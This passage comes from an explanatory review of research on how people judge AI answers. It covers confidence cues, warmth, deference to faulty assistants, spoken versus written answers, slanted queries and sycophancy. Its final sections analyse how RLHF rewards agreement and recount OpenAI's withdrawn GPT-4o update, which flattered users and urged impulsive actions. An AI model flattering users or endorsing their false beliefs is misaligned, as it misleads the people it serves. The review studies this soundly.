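The researchers measured how well people told right answers from wrong ones by calculating how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. The models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the participants scored about 0.6 for all three models. The models' probabilities contained a fair amount of information about their errors, but the explanations conveyed very little of it.

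In the second experiment, the researchers told the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of their actual probabilities, and varied the length of the explanations. Participants' confidence in the answers rose with each step from "not sure" to "sure". It also rose with length. It was lowest when the model gave only its answer and how sure it was, higher with explanations of 24 to 34 words, and highest with long explanations, which had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. But longer explanations did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Their score on this was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

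This looks like the old rule that length implies strength, which Sundar mentions as a textbook heuristic. Confident wording is different, because people were right to pay attention to it. It misled them only because the experimenters had made it unrelated to the model's probabilities. If an assistant matched its wording to those probabilities, confident wording would be a useful cue again.

Steyvers and colleagues also report that people overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. But the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were uncertain, so GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of its set and PaLM 2 on 50%. Someone used to a chatbot doing better than that would have overestimated the models' accuracy here without being especially gullible. The choice of questions doesn't so easily explain why people couldn't tell good answers from bad ones,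 though newer models may write differently.

Supporting material doesn't necessarily prevent overconfidence. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true with the help of retrieved passages, a model's explanation, both or neither. People without help had low confidence throughout. Those with help had average confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when their judgments were wrong. Explanations alone produced lower confidence than retrieved passages did, on both right and wrong judgments, which is weak evidence against the idea that a model's prose is uniquely persuasive.

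### Warmth and personal touches

Makers also build many social cues into assistants. Bhat and Long (2025), in *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, put the same ten prompts to six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Replika. They found affirming language across the systems, and most displayed text gradually, as if someone were typing. They regard the typing effect as simulated thought, but language models do generate text piece by piece, so part of the delay may be real. Bhat and Long recorded how common these features are and don't claim that they cause people to believe anything.

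In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) ran an experiment with 407 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read about an invented city that wanted a flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other services. Each participant decided whether to approve that budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then chatted with an assistant built on GPT-5.4, which used the same prepared arguments in every chat to argue that the experts had exaggerated the risks.

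Only the presentation varied. The warm version praised the user's question and added emojis. The personalised version explained its points with analogies from the user's job, studies or hobbies. Some participants got both treatments and some got neither.

The plain assistant was the most persuasive. Warmth alone and personalisation alone each reduced the shift away from the experts by about seven points on the 100-point scale. The two together did about as well as the plain version. Neither treatment detectably changed how much people trusted the assistant. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and tailoring may have looked like attempts to persuade, or that the analogies diluted the arguments, but they did not test either explanation.

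The assistant's style hardly affected people's decisions. Whichever version they used, between 54% and 60% of the people who first approved the budget rejected it after the chat. Only 9.5% of those who first rejected it switched to approving it. That is a large shift after a few minutes of chatting with an assistant that contradicted the experts. But the experiment had no group that reconsidered without chatting, and the assistant always had the last word, so it is unclear how much of the change came from its arguments and how much from hearing only one side last. The decision also had no correct answer, so we can't tell whether the people who switched ended up better or worse off. People who rated themselves more knowledgeable about AI thought the assistant was less competent but followed it more often.

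Earlier results on personalisation are mixed. Yazan and colleagues describe one experiment in which a personalised GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans, and another with about 77,000 participants in which personalisation made no useful difference. A third team first identified personalisation as the most effective strategy, but found no significant difference after adding a group that received untailored answers. The older evidence for warmth is better, linking it to trust and to charitable donations. Emojis and "Great question" are also a crude form of warmth, and a warm speaking voice might work differently. Still, on this evidence, the cook has more reason to worry about a plain, competent-sounding answer than about a gushing one.

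### "Cognitive surrender"

Shaw and Nave (2026) tested what happens when people have to give their own answer, which a trust rating does not show. In three experiments, reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, they gave 1,372 participants puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

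In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a version of ChatGPT embedded in the survey. Hidden instructions made it randomly give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short rationale. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access to the assistant got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty. The last two figures include the nearly half of puzzles on which people never opened the chat. When people consulted it, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

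Access to the assistant also raised people's average confidence to 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for those working alone, although about half of its answers were wrong. People who happened to get more faulty answers were not significantly less confident.

Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, which means adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, which means strategically handing a task to a tool such as a calculator. They also propose that AI now works as a "System 3" beside intuition and deliberation. Their own school, Wharton Executive Education (2026), presents this idea as filling a gap in older theories of thinking. The results do not depend on that theory, since they would look the same if one regarded the chatbot as an adviser of unknown quality.

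The word "surrender" implies more than Shaw and Nave observed. When people consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they followed its answer 73.2% of the time, and each of these cases counted as surrender. But the wrong answers were the ones that people tend to reach by themselves. A participant who had already decided on ten cents, and then saw the assistant agree, would count as surrendering even though she had made the mistake on her own. Such cases cannot explain the drop from 45.8% to 31.5%, because the puzzles that got faulty answers were chosen at random. The assistant clearly led some people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided, but it is less clear how many of them had stopped thinking.

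Accuracy was lower under time pressure. In the second experiment, some participants had 30 seconds per puzzle. Among those who consulted the assistant at least twice, accuracy under the time limit was 71.3% when the assistant was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. Without a time limit, the figures were 80.0% and 20.4%. These participants had chosen to use the assistant, so they may differ from the others in other ways.

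### The case for deferring anyway

The same experiments contain a good argument for the shortcut. Shaw and Nave made their assistant wrong about half the time, and few people would keep using one that bad. They acknowledge themselves that deferring to a better system can be "adaptive or even optimal". One can work out how accurate the assistant would have to be for access to it to pay. If it is right with probability *p*, and people treat its answers as they did in the first experiment, the break-even point is where:

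71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*) = 45.8

This gives *p* ≈ 0.36. An assistant that was right only four times in ten would still have raised people's scores, because they did so poorly alone. With an assistant that was right nine times in ten, they would have scored about 67%. Copying its every answer would have scored 90%, so the larger loss would come from people not deferring to it.

People can also lower their scores by overriding an assistant. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people chose a different answer from the model's 18% of the time. They were right in 33% of those cases, while the model was right in 39%. Their suspicions had some basis, since the model did worse on these questions than on the rest.

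The break-even calculation depends on how well people could do alone. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they were right. The last column below shows the result of the same calculation for each group.

| Group | Without AI | AI right | AI wrong | Break-even accuracy of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
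| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third experiment, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third experiment, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

An assistant has to be more accurate to help people who are trying hard, though most current assistants would presumably get more than 53% of ordinary questions right. The calculation also assumes that people's habits stay the same as the assistant improves, and they may not. Axios raises the possibility that people will stop checking altogether once AI is right often enough, in which case they would no longer catch its remaining errors.

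Average accuracy also counts all errors equally. Suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time and checking an answer takes three minutes. The cook would spend an hour on checks for every error she found. That hour is reasonable if the errors are about poison, but not if they are about the capital of Mongolia. She can judge what is at stake before she hears the answer, and how smoothly it is delivered is almost no help in deciding whether to check it.

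People can be selective in this way. When participants in the third experiment had rewards and feedback, they rejected 42.3% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% without them, and accepted slightly more of the right ones. But they found out within seconds whether each answer was correct. The cook may never find out, because a mild stomach ache the next morning could have come from anything she ate.

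## Is a spoken answer believed more than a written one?

Steyvers, Shaw, Yazan and their colleagues all gave people written answers, but smart speakers answer aloud. To find out whether this matters, researchers had some people read a statement and others hear the same words. The listeners tended to believe it slightly more. In the experiments that included false statements, much of the difference came from those statements, so hearing seems to weaken people's suspicion of errors more than it strengthens their belief in general.

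### The same words, read and heard

In *Is Hearing Really Believing?*, Gaiser and Utz (2024) compared a smart speaker with a search engine in two preregistered experiments, with 399 people living in Germany in the first and 398 in the second. They told participants that the answers came from Yoursearch, a new product they described as a search engine to some and a smart speaker to others. Each participant got one answer to each of six questions. The search engine group read it in the style of a search result, and the smart speaker group played a recording of the same text in the voice of Amazon's Alexa.

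Two questions were about health risks, such as those of e-cigarettes. Two asked for simple facts, such as the number of bones in the human body, and two asked what to do in a situation such as meeting a wolf. In each pair, one answer was accurate and the other contained false information or bad advice, such as feeding the wolf. After each answer, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well the words "authentic", "believable" and "accurate" described it.

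In the first experiment, listeners gave an average rating of 5.66 and readers 5.44. In the second, the averages were 5.75 and 5.54. Both differences are about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, a random listener would give higher ratings than a random reader about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the format made no difference.

| Average credibility rating (1 to 7) | Read | Heard |
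|---|---|---|
| First experiment, accurate answers | 5.79 | 5.79 |
| First experiment, false answers | 5.16 | 5.48 |
| Second experiment, accurate answers | 5.84 | 5.94 |
| Second experiment, false answers | 5.24 | 5.56 |

In the regressions, the advantage of speech for accurate answers was 0.12 points in the first experiment and 0.11 in the second, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero. For false answers, the advantage was 0.32 points in both experiments. Errors lowered both groups' ratings, but listeners' ratings fell only about half to two thirds as much as readers'.

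Readers still rated the false answers above 5 out of 7, so many of them must have missed the errors too. Hearing a false answer instead of reading it adds about five percentage points of belief if we treat the scale as running evenly from 0 to 1, although a rating is not the same as a degree of belief.

### The source nobody mentions

Gaiser and Utz also varied the source, because a 2021 audit by Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos had found that the source of most of Alexa's responses was unknown. Some answers cited a reputable source, such as an official authority or a public broadcaster. Others cited a weak one, such as a lifestyle magazine, or none.

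In the first experiment, readers rated answers with a reputable source 5.65 and answers without a source 5.37, hardly higher than the 5.30 they gave answers with a weak source. Listeners rated answers with a reputable source 5.80 and answers without one 5.79. They did pay attention to the sources they heard, since a weak source lowered their rating to 5.40, but they did not seem to miss a source when none was given.

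This contrast between readers and listeners did not replicate in the second experiment. Readers rated unsourced answers 5.58 and those from reputable sources 5.60, and the interaction between source and modality was not significant. (The paper's regression table still lists a significant coefficient for unsourced speech, which seems inconsistent with the text.) Listeners again rated the two about equally, with 5.91 for unsourced answers and 5.81 for those from reputable sources. So there is decent evidence that people rate an unsourced spoken answer about as highly as one from a reputable source, but it is unclear whether speech is responsible.

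Two other findings from the first experiment failed to replicate. When sources were missing, readers and listeners had differed more if they cared little about the topic, but the second experiment showed no sign of this. Listeners had also rated the smart speaker itself as more credible than readers rated the search engine, but in the second experiment that difference was smaller and not significant.

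Franziska Gaiser defended a dissertation on the subject in March 2026. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), a summary from IWM, the research institute in Tübingen where she did the work, reports her finding that people appreciate the convenience of smart speakers and rarely question the answers. It also repeats the finding that people rate the same information as more credible when they hear it than when they read it, even if no source is given.

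### Listening or conversing?

Unlike a search result, a smart speaker answers aloud and replies to a question as a person would. Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, tried to separate the effects of these two differences by adding a chatbot whose answer people read on a screen as part of a conversation.

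The first experiment had 556 participants in the United Kingdom. Some read what looked like Wikipedia articles, some watched screen recordings of ChatGPT typing, and some watched videos of Alexa answering aloud. The wording was the same in all three groups. Each answer had an accurate version and one with two to four errors, and the researchers varied which version people got. They included contradictions as well as factual errors, so that people could catch some without knowing the subject. For example, one answer recommended making loud noises near a wolf to avoid being noticed.

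The second experiment had 666 participants and gave some of them versions without brand names. In both experiments, people found the spoken answers more credible than the encyclopedia text and were worse at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones. Removing the brand names made no detectable difference, so the result doesn't depend on what people think of Alexa or Wikipedia. But the effect of presentation was much smaller in the second experiment, where it accounted for about 3% of the otherwise unexplained variation in ratings, compared with about 11% in the first.

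The results for the typed chatbot differed between the two experiments. In the first, people judged answers from the chatbot about as well as those from the encyclopedia, and better than those from Alexa. In the second, they did worse with the chatbot than with the encyclopedia, and about as badly as with the voice assistant. Anderl and colleagues conclude that listening and conversation each make errors harder to notice. That is plausible, but the experiments show the combined effect more clearly than either separate effect. They are also not fully independent of the earlier work, because the two papers share an author, Utz, and some questions.

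Participants also rated how trustworthy they found each kind of source in general, and they rated online encyclopedias highest. People can evidently say they trust Wikipedia more than Alexa and still find a particular statement more convincing when it comes from Alexa. Surveys of how much people trust AI may therefore be poor evidence of whether they believe its answers.

### Adding a voice to the text

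Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, showed everyone the text and let some people hear it as well. They recruited 2,165 adults in the United States, who put 20 prepared questions about health, medications, careers, travel and cooking to a simulated AI system. After each answer, participants rated how accurate it was, how risky it would be to rely on it if it were wrong, and whether they would check it against other sources.

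People who also heard the answer rated it as more accurate. The effect was larger for answers about health and smaller for answers about medications and careers. Hearing the answer made no detectable difference to perceived risk, to people's intention to check, or to how trustworthy they found the system overall. With more than 43,000 ratings of accuracy, even a very small difference can be statistically significant.

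The result on checking agrees with what people did in the experiment by Anderl and colleagues. Of the 600 people who originally took part, 44 looked up the information online, and the rate did not differ significantly between readers and listeners. But all of them were using a computer or another device with a screen, so checking was easier for them than it would be for the cook, who would have to dry her hands first.

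### Hearing about something new

*Language Modality Influences Risk Perception* (Geipel, Hadjichristidis and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments with 984 participants in total. People read or heard descriptions of new, unfamiliar technologies, such as vaccine strips and a bottle made of nanoplastic, and then rated the risks and benefits from 1 to 9. Each description mentioned both advantages and disadvantages. The speakers had an ordinary Midwestern accent, and readers also saw a photo of the speaker and heard them give the general instructions.

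In the third experiment, listeners rated new technologies as more beneficial and less risky than readers did. Listeners rated the benefits at 7.07 and the risks at 5.79, a gap of 1.28 points, while readers rated them at 6.67 and 6.37, a gap of 0.30. The same people also rated nuclear energy, pesticides and genetically modified food, but for these, whether they listened or read made no difference. Geipel and colleagues had predicted this, because people already have settled feelings about familiar technologies.

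Participants also reported how much they liked each technology. Listeners felt more positive about the new ones, which statistically accounted for part of the difference in ratings. Liking a technology is close to judging it beneficial, though, so the two measures may partly capture the same opinion.

We can't tell from these experiments whether listeners were more often wrong, since there is no correct rating for a vaccine strip. The results do suggest that a spoken answer might have the most influence on unfamiliar topics. Hearing about peeled green potatoes may change little for the cook if she has eaten them all her life, but if she asks about a food additive she has never heard of, a calm voice listing its advantages and drawbacks could leave her more favourable towards it than the same words on a screen.

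### Some voices do better than others

A synthetic voice's accent may affect how accurate people think its statements are. In one study, 199 American students heard statements from a supposed new smart-speaker app, half in American and half in British synthetic voices. Those who rarely used voice assistants rated the statements in British voices 3.7 points more accurate on a 100-point scale, while frequent users showed no such difference. Students also rated accurate statements above inaccurate ones by a smaller margin in the British voices (8.1 points) than in the American voices (12.0 points).

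This is suggestive, but I would not rely on it alone, because the researchers analysed eight ratings and the accent effects only just reached significance. Earlier work with human speakers is mixed, and several experiments found no effect of regional accents on belief. *Believing Anthropomorphism* also describes an investment experiment by Torre and colleagues, in which people entrusted more money to a system with a standard southern British accent than to one with a regional accent such as Liverpool's, but only when the system gave them good returns.

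Qiu and Benbasat, whom Gaiser and Utz cite, found that people judged product recommendation systems more credible when the voice sounded more human, and attributed this to a stronger sense of social presence. *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (2025) tested synthetic female voices in Mandarin that emphasised particular options. When the voice was friendly, emphasising an option raised the share of people who chose it from 34.8% to 55.9%.

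But people did not always trust a friendly voice more. In one comparison, friendliness lowered trust from 4.91 to 4.42, and one participant called it too casual for the context. In another, trust rose from 3.29 to 3.85. A voice can evidently influence a choice while making the listener more wary, which is another reason not to treat trust ratings as a measure of influence. This also fits with Yazan and colleagues' finding that warmth did not make the assistant more persuasive in written chat.

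### When speech has no advantage

The most direct contrary result comes from a 2021 study of false messages in messaging apps by Sundar, Molina and Cho. Gaiser and Utz report that people in the study found video more credible than audio or text, but that audio and text did not differ significantly. Perhaps this is because a message in such an app seems to come from a person whether it is written or spoken, so a voice adds less than it does to a search result. Older studies also disagree. Those Sundar cited in 2008 found text more credible, but others found television news more credible than newspapers. The claim that speech is more credible is therefore best supported when a talking assistant is compared with written reference material.

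Hearing an answer can also make it seem worse. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) had people rate pairs of AI responses to 100 prompts, either as text or as audio, and examined the prompts on which readers and listeners disagreed most. When a user asked for an interesting fact about fish, a reader praised the response that gave several, while a listener complained that it "went off course". Stray formatting hardly bothered readers, who could skip it, but it ruined a response for listeners.

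These were extreme cases, and the raters were choosing the response they preferred, not judging whether they believed it. Still, the listeners were clearly not uncritical in general. They were quick to object to padding and odd noises, which are easy to hear, whereas a false number in a well-formed sentence sounds no different from a correct one.

### Why might people believe a voice?

Utz's article for a general audience, *Hearing or Reading*, gives two explanations. A humanlike voice makes people feel that they are talking with an intelligent being, and in conversation we normally assume that others are telling the truth. Spoken language is also harder to process, because a listener cannot go back over it to find inconsistencies. Other researchers add mental load and missing sources. Utz's article says that people regard false information as "far more credible" when an assistant reads it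 out, but this overstates a difference of a third of a point on a seven-point scale.

Social presence, the feeling of interacting with an intelligent being, has some support as an explanation for why people believe spoken answers more. Anderl and colleagues asked participants how strongly they felt it. In the first experiment, the average was 3.41 out of 7 for the voice assistant (Alexa), 3.72 for the typed chatbot (ChatGPT) and 2.49 for the encyclopedia. People who felt it more strongly also found the information more credible. But Alexa did not score higher than ChatGPT on social presence, so social presence cannot explain why people found Alexa more credible in that experiment.

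The results of Cohn and colleagues are similarly puzzling. Adding a voice made the system seem more humanlike, and people who saw it as more humanlike also rated it as more trustworthy, but adding a voice did not raise trust ratings. Its effect on trust may have been too small to detect. Or trusting people may be more inclined to see a machine as humanlike, in which case the correlation would not be evidence that a voice increases trust.

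The evidence on mental load is mixed. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022), a review of research on search by conversation, reports that users need more mental effort when text results are simply read aloud to them. *The Use of Voice Assistant for Psychological Assessment Elicits Empathy and Engagement* cites Rzepka and colleagues as finding that talking to an assistant takes less effort than typing to it. These findings could both be true, since listening to a list of search results is harder than asking one question and hearing one reply. Gaiser and Utz cite Ischen and colleagues, who found that people did more cognitive processing with a voice assistant than with a text-based one.

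Anderl and colleagues found no difference in how much mental effort readers and listeners said they had made. Everyone in the first experiment reported about 85 out of 100, which is a lot for a few short paragraphs, so this measure may not be very informative. People found the spoken answers harder to understand. That should have made the spoken answers less believable, because Newman and Schwarz found that people believe a recording less when it is hard to hear. Fluency therefore can't explain why speech did better here.

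Listeners' inability to reread fits the results well, because rereading should matter mainly when there is an error to find. It cannot be the whole explanation, since Cohn and colleagues left the text on the screen and the voice still raised accuracy ratings, though they did not test whether people noticed errors. A better test, which none of these experiments ran, would show some people text that disappears after one reading and give some listeners a replay button.

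The researchers directly tested only one of these explanations, missing sources, while comparing reading with listening. It can't account for the basic difference either. When an answer named a reputable source, listeners still rated it higher than readers did, by 0.15 points in Gaiser and Utz's first experiment and 0.21 in their second. Missing sources probably matter more outside the laboratory, where written answers often come with links and spoken ones often don't.

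My guess is that people trust a spoken answer a little more because it feels like conversation, and that they miss errors because they can't reread it. This would explain most of the results, but nobody has yet varied the two factors separately in the same study.

### From recordings to live conversation

Most of these experiments measured belief with a rating given moments after a short, scripted answer. Participants hadn't chosen the question, and in the experiments by Gaiser, Anderl and their colleagues, they didn't talk to an assistant. Anderl and colleagues think real interaction would strengthen the effect because it would feel more like a conversation. Gaiser and Utz add that people often do something else while they listen, which would leave less attention for spotting mistakes. On the other hand, someone who wants to know whether her dinner is safe to eat may listen more carefully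 than a participant paid a few pounds to rate sentences about Slovenia.

Alexa reading a fixed text in 2023 also sounds little like current systems, which can listen and talk at the same time. More recent experiments use live conversation, but they mostly measure things other than belief. Jain and Wang (2026), in *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation*, analysed 957 debates between university students and an AI opponent. Students who spoke used more words and repeated themselves more than those who typed, but they also explored a wider range of ideas. This does not suggest that talking makes people passive, at least when the AI is set up to disagree with them.

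*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a randomised experiment in which people used text or voice chatbots over an extended period. People responded more emotionally to the text chatbots and told them more about themselves. An engaging voice sounded happier than a neutral one, but did not consistently lead to more emotional conversations. The study didn't measure whether people believed what the chatbots told them, but its results count against the assumption that a voice always creates a closer relationship.

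*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) comes closer to answering the question, since its AI changed people's beliefs in both spoken and written dialogue. But only 24 people took part in the spoken version, and they saw a transcript as they talked. The study compared the spoken dialogue with a control conversation on another topic, not with the same arguments in text.

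Unlike scripted recordings, live assistants do not give the same answer in speech and in writing. For Tom's Guide's *I compared ChatGPT's voice vs text modes side-by-side*, a journalist gave both modes the same requests. The written replies had headings, examples and an explanation of the reasoning, while the spoken ones gave the same basic advice in a single paragraph. This was one informal test, but it shows why the laboratory results may not apply to live assistants. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were less confident in an AI's answers when the explanations were shorter. A cook who asks aloud may therefore find an answer more credible because it is spoken but less credible because it is brief, and it is hard to say which effect would be larger.

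## Why do answers come to fit what the asker thinks?

A cook who wonders about her green potatoes can ask "Are green potatoes safe?" or "Green potatoes are fine once you peel them, right?" The second question reveals her opinion. That opinion can affect what she ends up believing at three points. She may ask a question that favours it, the assistant may lean towards it in the reply, and she may check the reply less carefully because she likes it. Only the assistant's leaning involves sycophancy, so she could keep her original belief even if the assistant were perfectly candid.

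### Questions that lean

Leung and Urminsky (2025) describe a narrow search effect, in which people type a query that presumes their own view and a system designed to return relevant results gives them material that supports it. Their paper, *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants.

In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs on topics such as caffeine and nuclear energy and wrote a search term for each. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis judged which way the terms leaned. The share that leaned one way or the other ranged from 9% on crime rates to 34% on the economic effects of coronavirus. The terms tended to lean towards what the person already believed, but the correlations were weak, from 0.13 to 0.24. The correlation was stronger, at 0.34, when 713 other people chose a food or drink whose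 health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of that group said they had worded their search to confirm what they believed, and the rest apparently typed what was on their minds.

The researchers randomly assigned people to google queries that leaned one way or the other, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Across six topics, the two groups' beliefs afterwards differed in the direction of the query, by between 0.29 and 1.39 standard deviations. When people in a further group saw identical results under different queries, their beliefs did not differ, so the earlier difference came from the search results rather than the wording of the queries.

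Another 774 people read replies from ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, to similarly slanted queries. Their beliefs about petrol prices, crime and nuclear energy differed by about half a standard deviation depending on which way the query was slanted, even though the replies acknowledged the opposing view.

These differences are large partly because the researchers assigned people to opposite queries. The effect was much smaller when people chose their own words. In a study of 751 people, each point of difference in prior beliefs about caffeine predicted a 0.64-point difference in beliefs after people searched in their own words, and a 0.55-point difference after they all used the same balanced query. The direction of people's own queries accounted for only 0.045 points. Leaning questions do help preserve people's beliefs, but most of the persistence in that study had other causes. Some of it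 was probably reasonable, since one search shouldn't overturn everything a person has learned about coffee.

Searching a second time did not help. Asking people beforehand how the opposite query might have changed their minds roughly halved the gap between the two groups, from 1.67 points to 0.87. Changing the system also worked. In a study of 793 people who asked a chatbot how age affects mental abilities, some received a balanced answer and others simply the most relevant one. The balanced answers left people with more favourable beliefs about ageing, by 0.58 points, and people found them just as useful. This shows that people took in material they had not asked for, but the study did not measure whether their beliefs became more accurate.

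### From keywords to conversation

People phrase things differently when they talk to a system than when they type keywords. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) tested whether this makes their questions more one-sided. The experiment used an early version of GPT-4, so it is now mainly of historical interest. In it, 115 Americans researched a disputed topic, such as forgiving student debt, and wrote a short essay. Some used a conventional search engine and others a chatbot, and both systems drew on the same balanced set of documents.

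The researchers then subtracted the share of each person's queries that went against their opinion from the share that went with it. The difference averaged 1.46 percentage points for the search engine and 15 to 16 for the chatbot, whether or not the chatbot gave references. People made only three or four queries each, so the chatbot's difference amounts to about half a query per person. Chatbot users also wrote longer and more opinionated queries, including one that began, "College here in the USA is disgusting overpriced and greedy."

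Their opinions did not change detectably, and their essays were no more one-sided than those of people who had used the search engine. But when they later read one article on each side, they more strongly favoured the one that matched their own view. Their agreement with the two articles differed by about 1.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 points in the search-engine group.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave some people a chatbot that agreed with them and others one that opposed them. The difference between agreeing and opposing queries was 15.57% with a neutral chatbot and about the same, 12.33%, with the opposing one, but rose to 42.92% with the agreeing one. People seem to have followed the chatbot's lead when it agreed with them. Those with the agreeing chatbot also moved 0.27 points further towards their existing view on a six-point scale, while those with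 the neutral one did not move on average. That comparison narrowly missed statistical significance, and the neutral group came from the first experiment, so people were not randomly assigned to it.

Neither experiment used speech, but Sharma and colleagues cite a study by Trippas and others in which people searched by talking to a human intermediary. Their queries were wordier and more varied than those in ordinary web search. If wordier queries reveal more of the speaker's opinion, voice assistants will receive more questions that favour one view than search boxes do.

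### Three ways to agree

When a question favors one answer, the assistant can go along with it in several ways. It can agree with the claim ("Yes, peeling makes them safe"). It can give only the supporting arguments, for example by explaining that solanine is concentrated near the skin but not that a bitter taste is a reason to throw the potato away. It can also affirm the person, for example by telling the cook she is sensible not to waste food.

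False claims are easier to catch than selective answers, because someone can check them against the facts. Every sentence in a selective answer may be true, so the listener would have to know what was left out. Selective answers are also hard to tell apart from ordinary helpfulness. If someone asks for the benefits of caffeine, an assistant that lists only the benefits is doing what she asked.

Affirming a person may do no harm. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated conversations with five language models and had one of the models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, label the techniques in the replies. Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of replies about mental health and 19.6% of replies overall. These figures don't measure sycophancy, because telling a depressed student that she can get better may be both true and useful. Affirmation becomes sycophantic when the praise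 or comfort goes beyond what the facts support, such as when an assistant congratulates someone on a plan to stop taking her medication.

Most of the formal work deals with the first kind. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, define it narrowly as endorsing a false belief that the user has stated or implied. They usefully exclude errors the model would have made anyway, such as a wrong answer from a model that doesn't know about solanine.

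### How training rewards agreement

After a language model has learned from large amounts of text, developers usually adjust it with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Human raters compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Developers use many such choices to build a reward model, a second program that gives any answer a score. The standard way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry formula:

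probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. Suppose that users state a false belief, and raters prefer an answer that agrees with it to one that corrects it 55% of the time. The scores that reproduce those choices differ by:

score of agreeing answer − score of correcting answer = ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20

Developers then train the assistant to produce answers with high scores, while keeping it fairly close to its original behaviour. In the idealised version that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × score) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The number β stands for how hard the training pushes. If all agreeing answers share one score and all correcting answers another, this gives:

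odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (0.55/0.45)^β

The table applies this to two questions. The untrained model agrees with the false belief 30% of the time on the first question, but only 1% of the time on the second, where it is more confident of the facts. The values of β are illustrative.

| Training pressure (β) | Agrees 30% of the time at first | Agrees 1% of the time at first |
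|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 54% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 76% | 7.0% |

A 55 to 45 preference for agreement among raters would be easy to overlook, but strong training on that preference can turn a model that usually corrects people into one that usually agrees with them. The model changes much less on questions where it was nearly certain before this training, so sycophancy should be worse on questions about green potatoes than on questions about the capital of Mongolia.

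The same process can also make a model more candid. If raters preferred the correcting answer 55% of the time, a β of 5 would reduce the 30% to about 14%. Strong preferences also count for more than weak ones. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 10% of the time in the tenth, where the error is glaring. The average difference in scores is then:

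(0.9 × 0.20) + (0.1 × −2.20) = −0.04

The scores are now slightly higher for correction than for agreement, although raters leaned towards agreement in most comparisons. So whether RLHF produces flattery depends on what the raters prefer.

There is some evidence that people prefer agreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites Mrinank Sharma and others (not the Sharma of the search experiments), who analysed existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. According to Shapira and colleagues, this held after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

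They also tested the scores directly, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies higher average scores on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, and favoured correction on the rest. Generating more candidate replies and keeping the one with the highest score made agreement more common on the questions where agreeing replies scored higher, and rarer on the others.

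Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder. They might also share the user's mistaken belief, so the agreeing answer looks correct to them. If the second reason matters, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the question also judges the answer, as happens when a user clicks thumbs-up on a chatbot's reply. Shapira and colleagues conjectured this but did not test it.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

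On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. On 2 May OpenAI wrote that, besides flattering people, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI explained that the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This fits the mechanism above, but a company's explanation of its own mistake is not a controlled experiment. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, it is also hard to say how much the ratings contributed.

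The new model had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in small trials seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the model anyway. If people like agreement, a trial that measures how much they like the model will not detect sycophancy.

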